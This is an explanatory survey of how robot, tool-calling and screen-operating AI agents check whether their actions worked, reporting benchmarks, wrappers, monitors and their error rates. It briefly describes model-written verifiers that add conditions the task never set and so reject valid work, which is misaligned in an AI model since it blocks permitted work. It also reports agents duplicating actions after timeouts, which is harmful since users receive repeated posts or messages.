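RoboJev shows how much a detector's score depends on where the recordings come from. Chen started from a general model, JEV-27B-VL, and trained it further on 52,598 robot recordings. The familiar robot in this table is the SO-101, a low-cost arm that appears in the training data, though the test recordings do not:

| Detector | Images from main camera | Familiar robot | Unseen labs and robots |
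|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| JEV-27B-VL, before tuning | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Tuning added 7 points on the SO-101, the familiar robot, and nothing elsewhere. Unfamiliarity does not explain the whole drop from 95.2% to 78.2%, because the general models also did much worse on the unseen set, and they had not been tuned on the SO-101. The SO-101 recordings must therefore be easier to judge. Even on the SO-101, RoboJev is not clearly better than GPT-6 Astra, because the 1.9-point difference is within the margin of error and Astra had fewer images. On two SO-101 tasks that Chen had kept out of the robot training data, Astra scored 96.3% and RoboJev 92.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in the table.

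In *FailBench*, which used recordings from the same SO-101 collection, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 71%. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The choice of attempts probably matters too, because Navasardyan and colleagues kept only attempts by the most successful control program, whose failures are likely to be subtler.

Unequal numbers of successes and failures in a test set can inflate a detector's accuracy even more. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. *FailBench* tested the same detector on a sample of 30 failures and 30 successes from RoboFAC's own recordings. The detector labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 53%. If the sample had contained the original share of failures, the detector's ordinary accuracy would have been 81%, almost exactly the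 published figure. The detector had therefore not got worse, but balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, so nearly always answering "failure" no longer produced a high score.

A detector can also learn to recognise how researchers made the failures. Real failures are slow and sometimes risky to collect, so Pacaud and colleagues made many of theirs from recordings of success. For some, they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the robot's actions. For others, they replaced the final image with a copy of the first, so that nothing seemed to have happened. Guardian caught 96% of the failures labelled "no progress", its best result for any kind of failed action. If those are the copied images, the detector only had to detect that two images were identical, whereas a real failed attempt usually leaves the arm or the object somewhere new.

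The test sets behind Guardian's headline figures contain 2,293 executed actions, and 2,000 of them came from the same procedure as its training data. *FailBench* closely reproduces Guardian's published results on the two sources that Pacaud's team built, with scores of 85% and 74%. On the other eleven sources that contain both successes and failures, Guardian averaged 59.6%, while the general model it was made from averaged 63.9%.

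That comparison may be somewhat harsh, because Guardian learned to judge single sub-tasks from images taken before and after, whereas most of the sources in *FailBench* are videos, some of much longer tasks. One of the two sources on which Guardian did well used a robot arm that was not in its training data, so its training carried over to some extent. All five tuned detectors scored below their starting models overall, but for Guardian and FailSense the difference was under half a point. The evidence supports tuning a detector for a particular robot and camera set-up and then testing it on that robot's own failures, but it gives little reason to expect the same detector to work in another lab.

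### What a detector's mistakes do to the robot

Pacaud and colleagues also connected detectors to a working robot arm, which could retry a step or revise its plan up to three times after an alarm. The arm put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half of the runs, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. Added up over the three tasks, the results were:

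| Detector | Successes without interference | Successes with interference |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, untuned | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untuned model helped a great deal when someone was disrupting the work but otherwise did some harm. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the harm to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. Bayes' rule would predict this, since the same rate of false alarms does more damage when most steps succeed. A detector that helps an unreliable robot can therefore become harmful as the robot improves.

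In simulation the gains were smaller. Over ten tasks, the success rate was 45% without a detector, 49% with the untuned model and 54% with Guardian. Detecting a failure does not give the robot the skill to fix it, and the robot still failed more than 80% of the time on some tasks, such as closing a grill.

### Success detection in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models

Google DeepMind uses a reasoning model to plan and follow progress, and an action model to move the arms and hands. Google DeepMind (2026) named success detection as one of the specialities of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the reasoning model it released in April 2026. Its successor, ER 2, came out in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that success detection now works on raw video instead of still images, so it can catch spills, slips and misalignments partway through an action. It also reports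 that ER 2 was the most accurate of the models compared.

Hansen and Xu also give figures for two related abilities, judging how far a task has progressed and finding the moment when something happens. To test the first, ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In finding moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. A model can evidently be good at spotting an event and still often misjudge how much of a task remains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists "success tracking" among the model's capabilities, which covers recognizing when a task is complete and when to try again.

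In November 2026 Google presented Gemini Robotics 2.5, an action model. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in which humanoid robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order the production line needed. A reasoning model followed the workflow, and the robots could correct deviations without human help. They succeeded 96% of the time. This rate measures finished work, not how well the robots detect their failures. If they had placed 96% of the parts correctly at the first attempt, they could have achieved the same rate without detecting any failures.

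## How do agents that call software tools check what their calls did?

Unlike a robot's gripper, a software tool replies to each call, and the reply often includes an explicit statement of whether the call worked. The reply can still mislead the agent, because it travels back over a network and can go wrong independently of the change the call was meant to make.

### Four ways a reply and its effect come apart

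Mansoor and colleagues identify four such cases, and one of their two test tasks can illustrate them all. In this task, the agent must activate a customer by creating a customer record, setting its status to active and sending exactly one welcome message.

- *Timeout after dispatch.* The service sends the welcome message, but its reply gets lost. The agent receives only a timeout error, and it would receive the same error if the message had never gone out.
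- *Delayed visibility.* The service sets the status to active, but a lookup straight afterwards reads a copy of the data that does not have the change yet.
- *Partial success.* The service creates the record but leaves some fields empty. It may still reply with the ordinary code for success.
- *Conflict with another writer.* Another program changes the record after the agent has read it, so the agent's call no longer fits the record and fails.

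A tool can also return a false success message when the network is working perfectly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined the simulated tools in four agent benchmarks. MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated health-record system, replies to every well-formed write that it "executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's makers documented this deliberate simplification in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. In AgentDojo, another benchmark, a car-rental tool repeats the requested end time in its success message without storing it.

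### Checking before a retry

The obvious response to a timeout is to send the request again. If the first request got through, though, the customer receives two welcome messages. Mansoor and colleagues therefore put a wrapper, a layer of software, between the model and the tool. For the welcome message, a suitable postcondition would be that the outbox contains one such message to this customer. The wrapper then works as follows:

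1. It sends the request with an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies the request. A service that supports these keys carries out the request for each key at most once, so a repeat with the same key has no further effect.
2. It reads the reply. After a plain success it reports success and stops. After a definite failure, such as a rejected address, it reports failure and stops.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, as a timeout is, the wrapper waits.
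4. A read-only verifier looks in the outbox.
5. If the verdict is *true*, the wrapper reports success. If it is *unknown*, the wrapper returns to step 2. If it is *false*, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key and returns to step 2.
6. When it has used up its permitted rounds, it reports failure.

If the message was sent and only the reply was lost, the verifier finds the message and the wrapper doesn't resend it. If the outbox is slow to update, the wait may give it enough time. If it doesn't, and the verifier wrongly returns *false*, the key still prevents a second message. Step 2 can still miss a partial success.

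The printed procedure can also end by reporting failure when the message may have been sent. This happens if the last verdict is *unknown*, or if the last round ends with a resend, because the wrapper doesn't then read the new reply or check the outbox. A model that acted on the report might send the message again.

The wrapper computes the key from the request itself:

k = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

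A hash turns its inputs into a short code, and the same inputs always give the same code. The length of the time period is a compromise. If it is a day, the service will ignore a second order for the same item even when the customer wanted it. If it is a minute, a call that the model repeats two minutes later gets a new key, and the service treats it as a new request.

### What the wrapper achieved in 300 runs

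Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper on customer activation and on the invoice task, running each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times. At the high fault level, the simulator had a 35% probability of causing a timeout, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict.

| Task | Faults | Success, no wrapper | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, no wrapper | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
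|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper cut duplicates in every row. Mansoor and colleagues call every reduction significant, but the p-values for customer activation at the low and medium levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

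The success rates for customer activation are harder to interpret. At the high level, every run with the wrapper succeeded, yet 20% of them repeated an action. Sending a second welcome message should count as a failure. Either the repeated actions were all in other steps, or the success test, like the postcondition printed in the paper, did not check how many messages were sent.

All the runs used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulated environment, and Google has since released much stronger models. The prompt for the comparison agent told it to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, so the experiment shows how harmful blind retries are, but not how often a model would make them without being told to.

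Another test measured the effects of checking and retrying separately. On customer activation at the medium level, success was about 58% with blind retries, 80% when the wrapper checked but never retried, and 72% with the full procedure. The gap between 80% and 72% may be due to chance, but retrying added little. Each retry is another call that can fail or create a duplicate.

### Requests that are still on their way

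Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested the same idea with newer models on six simulated services, and compared the results with a complete record of every effect. The instructions told the agents to perform each action exactly once. The table shows how often they managed this when something went wrong:

| Model | No wrapper | Verify before retry |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% |
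| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 73% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 62% |

The wrapper barely helped because the stronger models already checked whether a write had worked before retrying it. Across six frontier models, only 0.5% of runs produced a duplicate when a write had worked but its reply was lost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

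The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of the runs in which the request was merely slow. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find its own, and published again. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the post appeared twice.

Li proves that checking cannot rule out a duplicate action when the action has no key. Suppose an agent always completes the task within *T* seconds of the timeout if the original request was lost. It must then resend within *T*. Suppose instead that the request is still travelling and will take effect after δ seconds, where δ > *T* + λ and λ is the delay before lookups show a change. Until then, every lookup gives the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore resends in this case too, and the action happens twice.

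Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each choice leads to when a lookup returns "not found" after a timeout. The numbers are how many times the action finally happens:

| Agent's choice | Original never ran | Original still running | Original ran, lookup out of date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

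Only a retry with the original key is right in every column. *Callability Is Not Operability* explains that verification helps an agent find out which situation it is in, while a key makes the same next step safe in all of them.

If the service guarantees a maximum delay, an agent can wait longer before the lookup instead of using a key. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised the share of runs without duplicates from 39% to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait raised that share to only 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. With keys available for every write, the agents reached 92% in under a minute.

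Across the four models in Li's results table, offering keys on every write cut duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. The keys also dealt with a fault that no later check can prevent, in which the network delivers one request twice and the agent receives an ordinary success reply. Agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

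The harness can avoid such mistakes by storing the key itself. Liu and colleagues found that a model's choice of key can depend on how the prompt labels an invalid one. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna the rules, the valid key and an invalid extra key. Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". The related models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered four simulated tasks, and OpenAI now has stronger models than all three.

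An unreliable lookup can do more harm than having none. In Li's experiment, the frontier models duplicated about 30% of the writes that they could look up but that had no key, compared with 13% of those they could not look up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer, but with one they trusted its result even though it could not yet show the write's effect. A more elaborate wrapper made this worse for GPT-6 Sol. The model was told that the wrapper would check before any repeat, so it asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate after slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

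### Outcome Monitors

Verify-before-retry applies only when a reply is visibly ambiguous, so it doesn't catch a *quiet failure*, which produces no error and a reply that looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a system that checks every reply for signs of quiet failure.

The system first learns rules from normal runs. A program compares each tool's calls with its replies and keeps only patterns that held every time. It may find that a flight tool always repeats the requested flight number, that prices are always positive, or that one field is always a fixed multiple of another plus a constant. Some rules need more examples than others; "always positive" needs three. From 400 normal runs, the program produced 15,041 rules without calling a language model.

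If a later reply breaks a rule, the monitor passes the reply on unchanged and attaches a note. One note flagged a temperature that had arrived as text instead of a whole number, and listed two tools the agent could use next: the same weather tool and a different weather service. The agent can ignore the note.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on ToolMaze, a benchmark where agents often fail to recover from tampered tool replies. Four models, two from DeepSeek and two from Qwen, each attempted 80 tasks with a quiet failure, once with the monitor and once without. The monitor raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%, but 230 of the 320 monitored attempts still failed. In 62 cases a model succeeded only with the monitor, and in 7 only without it. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 of 80 tasks with the monitor, up from 5 without it. None of the five models was among the strongest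 available in late 2026.

### Why the list of alternative tools mattered

A separate experiment with the two DeepSeek models attached the same general warning to every reply, whether or not it looked suspect. The models completed 43 of 114 tasks when the warning came with a list of alternative tools, 30 with the warning alone, and 29 with neither. Almost all of the gain therefore disappeared without the list, although this experiment did not test notes triggered by the detector. In another test, naming the exact rule that a reply had broken was no better than a vague warning when both came with the list, but the test was too small to detect a difference of less than about 18 percentage points.

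The agents seem to have needed to know what to do next more than what had gone wrong. None of the tools' descriptions named the substitutes, so the agents could read about them only in the list. No experiment supplied the list without a warning, so it is unclear how much the warning contributed. The detector did make warnings much rarer, with 80 to 91 per model instead of about 600.

### What the monitor missed

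On ToolMaze, the detector caught 79.6% of the quiet failures and raised false alarms on 1.39% of normal replies. By Bayes' rule, about 75% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of replies were faulty, and about 37% if 1% were. False alarms also add up over a run. In 114 runs without faults, the monitor attached 16 mistaken notes. The completion rate did not change, but five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. Some of those differences may be chance.

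The detector did much worse on faults outside its learned rules. Panthi and Abdelfattah took eight kinds of fault from a published account of failures in a working agent system and had an author who had not seen the rules write them up. Detection fell to about 46%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the detector caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as a number in the wrong field, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

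Completion did not improve in that test, partly because about two thirds of the tasks succeeded despite the fault. It did not improve on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, either. The detector fired in all 32 faulty runs there, but 25 tasks succeeded with the monitor and 25 without it. A fault can still do damage when the task is completed. In the unmonitored runs where Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the false value, it spread to a later call or the final answer about a fifth of the time, and most of the runs where it spread still passed.

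The monitor also tests the observation rather than the state, so it would miss a normal-looking receipt for a refund that never happened.

### Who supplies the postcondition?

Mansoor and colleagues wrote their postconditions by hand, which takes work for every new task. Outcome Monitors avoid most of that work, but their rules describe what replies normally look like, which may have little to do with what the user wanted.

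Documentation is another possible source of checks, but it can be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues turned tools' descriptions into conditions that a program could test, and a person or a language model had to write each one. The description of one tool for buying mobile data listed an active phone line as a requirement, but the tool's makers had disabled that check in the code, so the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. A mismatch like this doesn't show whether the code or the description is at fault. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent look up the status of a long task. But according to *Callability Is Not Operability*, it doesn't specify what evidence would prove that the task had its intended effect.

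*Contract2Tool* (2026) also uses recordings of the state before and after successful calls and treats the differences as the tool's effects, which can reveal effects that the documentation omits. But even a hundred recordings of a messaging tool would show only that each call adds a message, not that a new customer should receive exactly one.

A model that has read the user's request could write the postcondition itself. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge whether a solution to a task is valid. The best model in their main comparison was GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI has since released a stronger one. Its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. On tasks that depend on the state of an environment, programs from all the models accepted an average of only 27.7% of valid solutions.

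Many of the faulty verifiers added conditions that were not in the task. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools and left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that lookup. Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers closely. In eight cases, the model had tested its verifier only on solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, it had never seen the verifier accept a solution.

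Models may be better at checking one action that the agent has just taken than at judging every valid way of completing a task, because checking one action is easier. Wrong rejections are still a concern for verify-before-retry. If a verifier rejects a successful action, the wrapper sends the request again, so the check causes a duplicate unless the service supports idempotency keys.

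## How do agents that operate a screen tell whether a click worked?

A click doesn't return a response the way a call to a software tool does. An agent that operates a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and menus made for human users, usually receives a new screenshot after each action and has to work out from it whether the action succeeded.

### Why a screenshot may not settle the question

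The obvious test is whether the screen changed, but this can mislead in both directions:

| | Screen changes | Screen stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Action worked | A menu opens | The click should open a sidebar, which is already open |
| Action failed | The click hits a neighbouring button | The click misses, or the program has frozen |

The sidebar example comes from *OSExpert* (2026), which tells its judging model to count such a click as correct. Some real effects are invisible. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays identical. *Tactile* (2026) points out that screenshots also usually don't show whether a control is enabled or has *focus*, which means it receives whatever the user types.

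Agents also struggle when an action takes effect late. *GUITester* (2026) describes phone agents that repeated the same action on an unresponsive control until the system ended the run. They could not tell a delayed action from one that would never take effect. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) therefore treats two questions separately after each action: whether it had a visible effect, and whether the screen is ready for the next observation.

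Ineffective actions can account for most of an agent's failures. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which 72.3% of failures over 1,265 runs were timeouts caused by repeating actions that did nothing. The share probably varies widely, since *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most common type of failure was different on each of three benchmarks.

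### Writing down the expected effect before acting

Zhang, Xue and colleagues built VeriGUI, a phone agent that predicts what each action will do to the screen. At every step *t*, the model writes:

1. its reasoning about the current screen, S_t;
2. a verdict on the previous action, V_t;
3. the next action;
4. the effect it expects from that action, E_t.

The verdict compares the current screen with the previous prediction:

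V_t = SUCCESS if S_t matches E_{t−1}, and NO_CHANGE otherwise

The prediction specifies the expected result before the action, but the model cannot label a result *unknown*, so a slow page counts as a failure. The NO_CHANGE label also covers clicks that opened the wrong page, which need a different remedy from clicks that did nothing.

The training data came from AndroidControl, a collection of about 15,000 recorded phone sessions. The recordings did not mark failed actions, so the team constructed some by pairing the screen from before an action with a history that listed the action as already performed. In these cases, which made up 30% of the examples, the right response was NO_CHANGE and a corrected action. The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for reporting failure after a success, and −2 for reporting success after a failure.

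In tests on the smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, adding the constructed failures raised the rate at which the model correctly recovered from ineffective actions from 29.7% to 45.5%, but accuracy on single steps barely changed. In the reinforcement learning stage, rewarding only correct actions gave a recovery rate of 44.9%. Rewarding correct verdicts as well raised it to 48.1%, and rewarding accurate predictions raised it to 51.1%. Across these three reward schemes, the share of simulated tasks completed rose only from 13.6% to 16.7%.

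The larger version, with 7 billion parameters, completed 25.1% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that runs real apps on a simulated phone. The model it was made from completed 14.9%. Much of that gain may come from ordinary training on phone tasks, because UI-S1-7B, another trained phone agent of the same size, completed 22.7%.

### A separate model that writes conditions and judges the result

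VeriGUI's checks are part of the acting model, so another agent would need retraining to use them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, instead trained a separate model with 8 billion parameters that can check an existing phone agent. After each action, it works as follows:

1. It receives the task, the action and its stated intention, up to five earlier actions, and the screenshots from before and after.
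2. It writes a precondition and a postcondition for the action.
3. It checks both against the screenshots and considers whether the step helps with the task.
4. It answers yes only if the action had its intended effect and the step was useful. Opening a time picker is useful, for example, even though the alarm is not set yet.
5. After a no, the harness adds the explanation to the agent's next prompt and tells the agent not to repeat the same coordinates or text.

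Q-Reflector is instructed to base the postcondition on the earlier screenshot, but it receives the earlier and later screenshots together, so the outcome could influence the postcondition.

Guo and colleagues trained it on 880 steps from 45 tasks in 40 apps. GPT-5.2 proposed the verdicts and the team corrected them. They then compared several judges on 1,082 steps from AndroidWorld:

| Judge | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
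|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-Reflector | 87% | 76% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 94% | 79% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 92% | 58% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Q-Reflector before training) | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 95% | 73% |

Models used as judges often approve too much, as GUI-Owl did here, but GPT-5.2 rejected almost half of the valid steps. Q-Reflector was more balanced, though it missed nearly five times as many invalid steps as GPT-5.2. The team ran GPT-5.2 and Haiku without their extra reasoning modes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

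A second test measured whether the checks helped two phone agents complete the 117 tasks of MobileWorld, another phone benchmark:

| Judge after each action | Tasks completed by GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Tasks completed by MAI-UI-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34 | 25 |
| The acting model, in a separate call | 49 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 34 |
| Q-Reflector, trained without conditions | 49 | 35 |
| Q-Reflector | 54 | 42 |

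Writing the conditions accounts for 5 of the 20 extra tasks completed with GUI-Owl and 7 of the 17 with MAI-UI. With 117 tasks in the test, differences of that size may be partly due to chance. When MAI-UI judged its own actions, it completed fewer tasks with written conditions (32) than without them (36).

Much of the benefit came from simply having a separate check, since GUI-Owl completed 15 more tasks when it judged its own actions. GPT-5.2 still helped despite raising many false alarms, perhaps because the agent receives each verdict only as a hint.

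### Describing the change before judging it

Desktop screens are larger and more crowded than phone screens, so a model can more easily miss the change that matters. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined 223 failed runs by GUI-Owl-32B on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a Linux desktop. Wrong verdicts by the checking model caused 61 of the failures. In 43 of these, the model misidentified what had changed on the screen, and in the other 18 it identified the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Guardian, the robot success detector, also made most of its mistakes in perception.

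The team's remedy, Evidence-First Reflection, splits the check into stages and needs no training:

1. An ordinary program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel. It draws numbered boxes around the areas that changed and a circle where the agent clicked.
2. A vision-language model describes the change in each box. It receives the type and coordinates of the action, but not its purpose. It also marks irrelevant changes, such as an updated clock.
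3. The system removes the irrelevant boxes.
4. The model receives the remaining boxes, the descriptions and the purpose of the action, and gives its verdict.

Withholding the purpose of the click should keep the model from describing what it expects to see. If it knows the click was supposed to open a menu, it may report a menu that is not there.

The method raised success rates with all four models that Ma and colleagues tried, by an average of 5.9 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks. The best of the four, Kimi-K2.5, rose from 52.4% to 59.7% on OSWorld-Verified. These are averages over three runs. With GUI-Owl-32B, the team also tested parts of the method separately:

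| Version of the check | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary single-stage check | 37.9% |
| Boxes only | 38.1% |
| Separate description only | 42.1% |
| Full method | 44.8% |
| Full method, but the model knows the purpose while describing | 43.5% |
| Full method, but the final verdict uses only the descriptions | 34.3% |

The boxes had almost no effect on their own. Most of the gain came from making the model describe the change before judging it, and withholding the purpose added only 1.4 points. The final judge still needs the screenshots, because without them the method did worse than the ordinary check (last row).

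### Training on constructed mistakes

GUI agents learn mostly from recordings of successful sessions, which can weaken their ability to recognise failure. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this ability with 1,206 examples. In each, a model sees two consecutive screenshots and the purpose of the action taken between them, and must judge whether the action achieved that purpose.

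InternVL2.5-8B, a general open model, correctly identified 51% of the unachieved purposes. After the usual training for GUI work, it identified only 22% of them, while accepting 94% of the achieved ones. When examples of this test and two related exercises were added to the training, it identified 94% of the unachieved purposes and 82% of the achieved ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer Google models have since surpassed, scored 88% on both kinds.

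The improvement did not carry over well to Guo and colleagues' AndroidWorld steps, where the retrained model rejected only 29% of the invalid ones. That test is stricter, because it also counts an action as invalid if it worked but did not help with the task. Another possible reason is that Wu and colleagues created their examples of unachieved purposes by having a model describe a different action, and such a mismatch may be easier to spot than a real failure.

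To train a complete agent, the team created examples of mistakes from successful recordings in two ways. First, a model rewrote the user's goal so that the recorded action became a plausible error, which the agent learned to recognise and undo. Second, the team inserted an action that had no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, and showed the same screenshot again. The agent then practised on simulated phones and learned from its own errors.

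On the harder practice tasks, an agent trained without any of this material succeeded 14.6% of the time. Training on the constructed mistakes raised that to 23.6%, and training on its own errors then raised it to 34.7%. That last stage also taught the agent the correct action for each error, so the gain cannot be attributed to better checking alone. The final agent scored 34.5% on AndroidWorld, close to the 33.0% of UI-TARS-7B, an earlier agent of similar size.

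### A text field that was never activated

Suppose an agent has to enter the surname "Okafor" in a form. It clicks just above the text field, so the field does not receive focus. The agent then types the name, but the field stays empty.

On a phone, the first error would be fairly obvious, because an on-screen keyboard normally appears when a text field has focus. On a desktop, the only sign of focus may be a thin blinking cursor. VeriGUI, Q-Reflector and GUI-Reflection are all designed for phones, so what follows is an extension of their methods to a desktop, not a report of a test.

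- **VeriGUI** would predict that a cursor will appear in the field. If it notices that the cursor is missing, it can click again. If it wrongly reports success, it will type the name and predict that "Okafor" will appear. The next screenshot then shows an empty field, which is much easier to recognise as a failure.
- **Q-Reflector** would write that the field should be active after the click. In the MobileWorld test, its software shrank screenshots to at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side, which could erase a thin cursor. After the typing, it would compare two images of an empty field with the postcondition that the field contains "Okafor". Its hint should prompt a click somewhere else.
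- **Evidence-First Reflection** would find no changed pixels near the click. A successful click would usually produce a small box around the cursor. But the cursor blinks, so a screenshot taken at the wrong moment could make a successful click look like a failure.
- **GUI-Reflection** has no separate check. The agent receives the recent screenshots and its past actions, and has to raise the problem in its own reasoning. Its training included clicks that did nothing, which should make this more likely.

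All four approaches give better evidence after the typing than after the click. Waiting until then to check is usually harmless, but in some programs, keys pressed outside a text field act as shortcuts and could delete or send something. Many desktop programs report which control has focus, and an agent that checked this before typing would avoid the problem.

### Freezing a run after an action that did nothing

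In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models detect that an action had no effect. They recorded agents at work in simulated environments, including an office chat program, and chose steps where much depended on the previous action. They then replaced the latest observation with the one before it, so the action appeared to have done nothing. Each model received this fixed record and wrote its next thought and action. The observations were *accessibility trees*, which list the elements of a screen as text, so the test did not depend on a model's ability to interpret images.

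In one case, the agent has to tell two colleagues, Mike and Mark, that their passwords are invalid. After telling Mike, it clicks to open the chat with Mark, but Mike's chat stays open. If the agent does not notice, it will send Mark's password to Mike.

Another model, o4-mini, scored the responses:

- **2** if the agent recognised that the action had failed and adapted, for instance by deliberately trying again or waiting;
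- **1** if it responded sensibly without mentioning the failure, for instance by repeating the click as if for the first time;
- **0** if it carried on as though the action had worked.

The table gives the share of zeros and the average score, rescaled to a maximum of 1. It omits two DeepSeek models whose tests were incomplete.

| Model | Carried on regardless | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 0.69 |
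| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 0.40 |

Small differences between models mean little. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 78 test cases, and o4-mini agreed with human scores on 76% of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

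A newer measurement comes from Zhang, Xue and colleagues, who gave models an unchanged phone screenshot and a history claiming that the last action had run. They counted how often a model repeated the failed action and how often it chose a correct recovery:

| Model | Repeated the action | Recovered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
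| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% |

These figures are not comparable with those from MIRAGE-Bench, which gives full marks for a deliberate retry. Most of GPT-5.1's responses were neither repeats nor correct recoveries. In those cases, it may have carried on as if the action had worked, or it may have chosen the right button and missed. It scored 30.0% for pointing to the right place on ordinary steps, compared with 65.5% for VeriGUI-7B. VeriGUI also had an advantage because its training included failures created in the same way as those in the test. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

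Bang and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three open models could return to an earlier state after being steered off course. They took runs that had succeeded, diverted the agent partway through, and let it continue for up to ten steps. They then replayed the rest of the original actions and checked whether the task still succeeded. This can expose changes that a screenshot would miss.

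The agents rarely restored the earlier state on their own. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly asking a model to go back raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points, so the agents had some ability they did not use unprompted. However, an agent can notice an error and repair it without going back, so the low rates do not measure how often the agents missed errors.

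## Can a model find its own mistakes without new evidence from the world?

Each of these checks on a screen agent starts from a new screenshot. Having the model reread its own work and correct its mistakes would take fewer resources, and in 2023 several research groups reported good results from such loops. Whether a loop works depends largely on where its feedback comes from.

### Three sources of feedback

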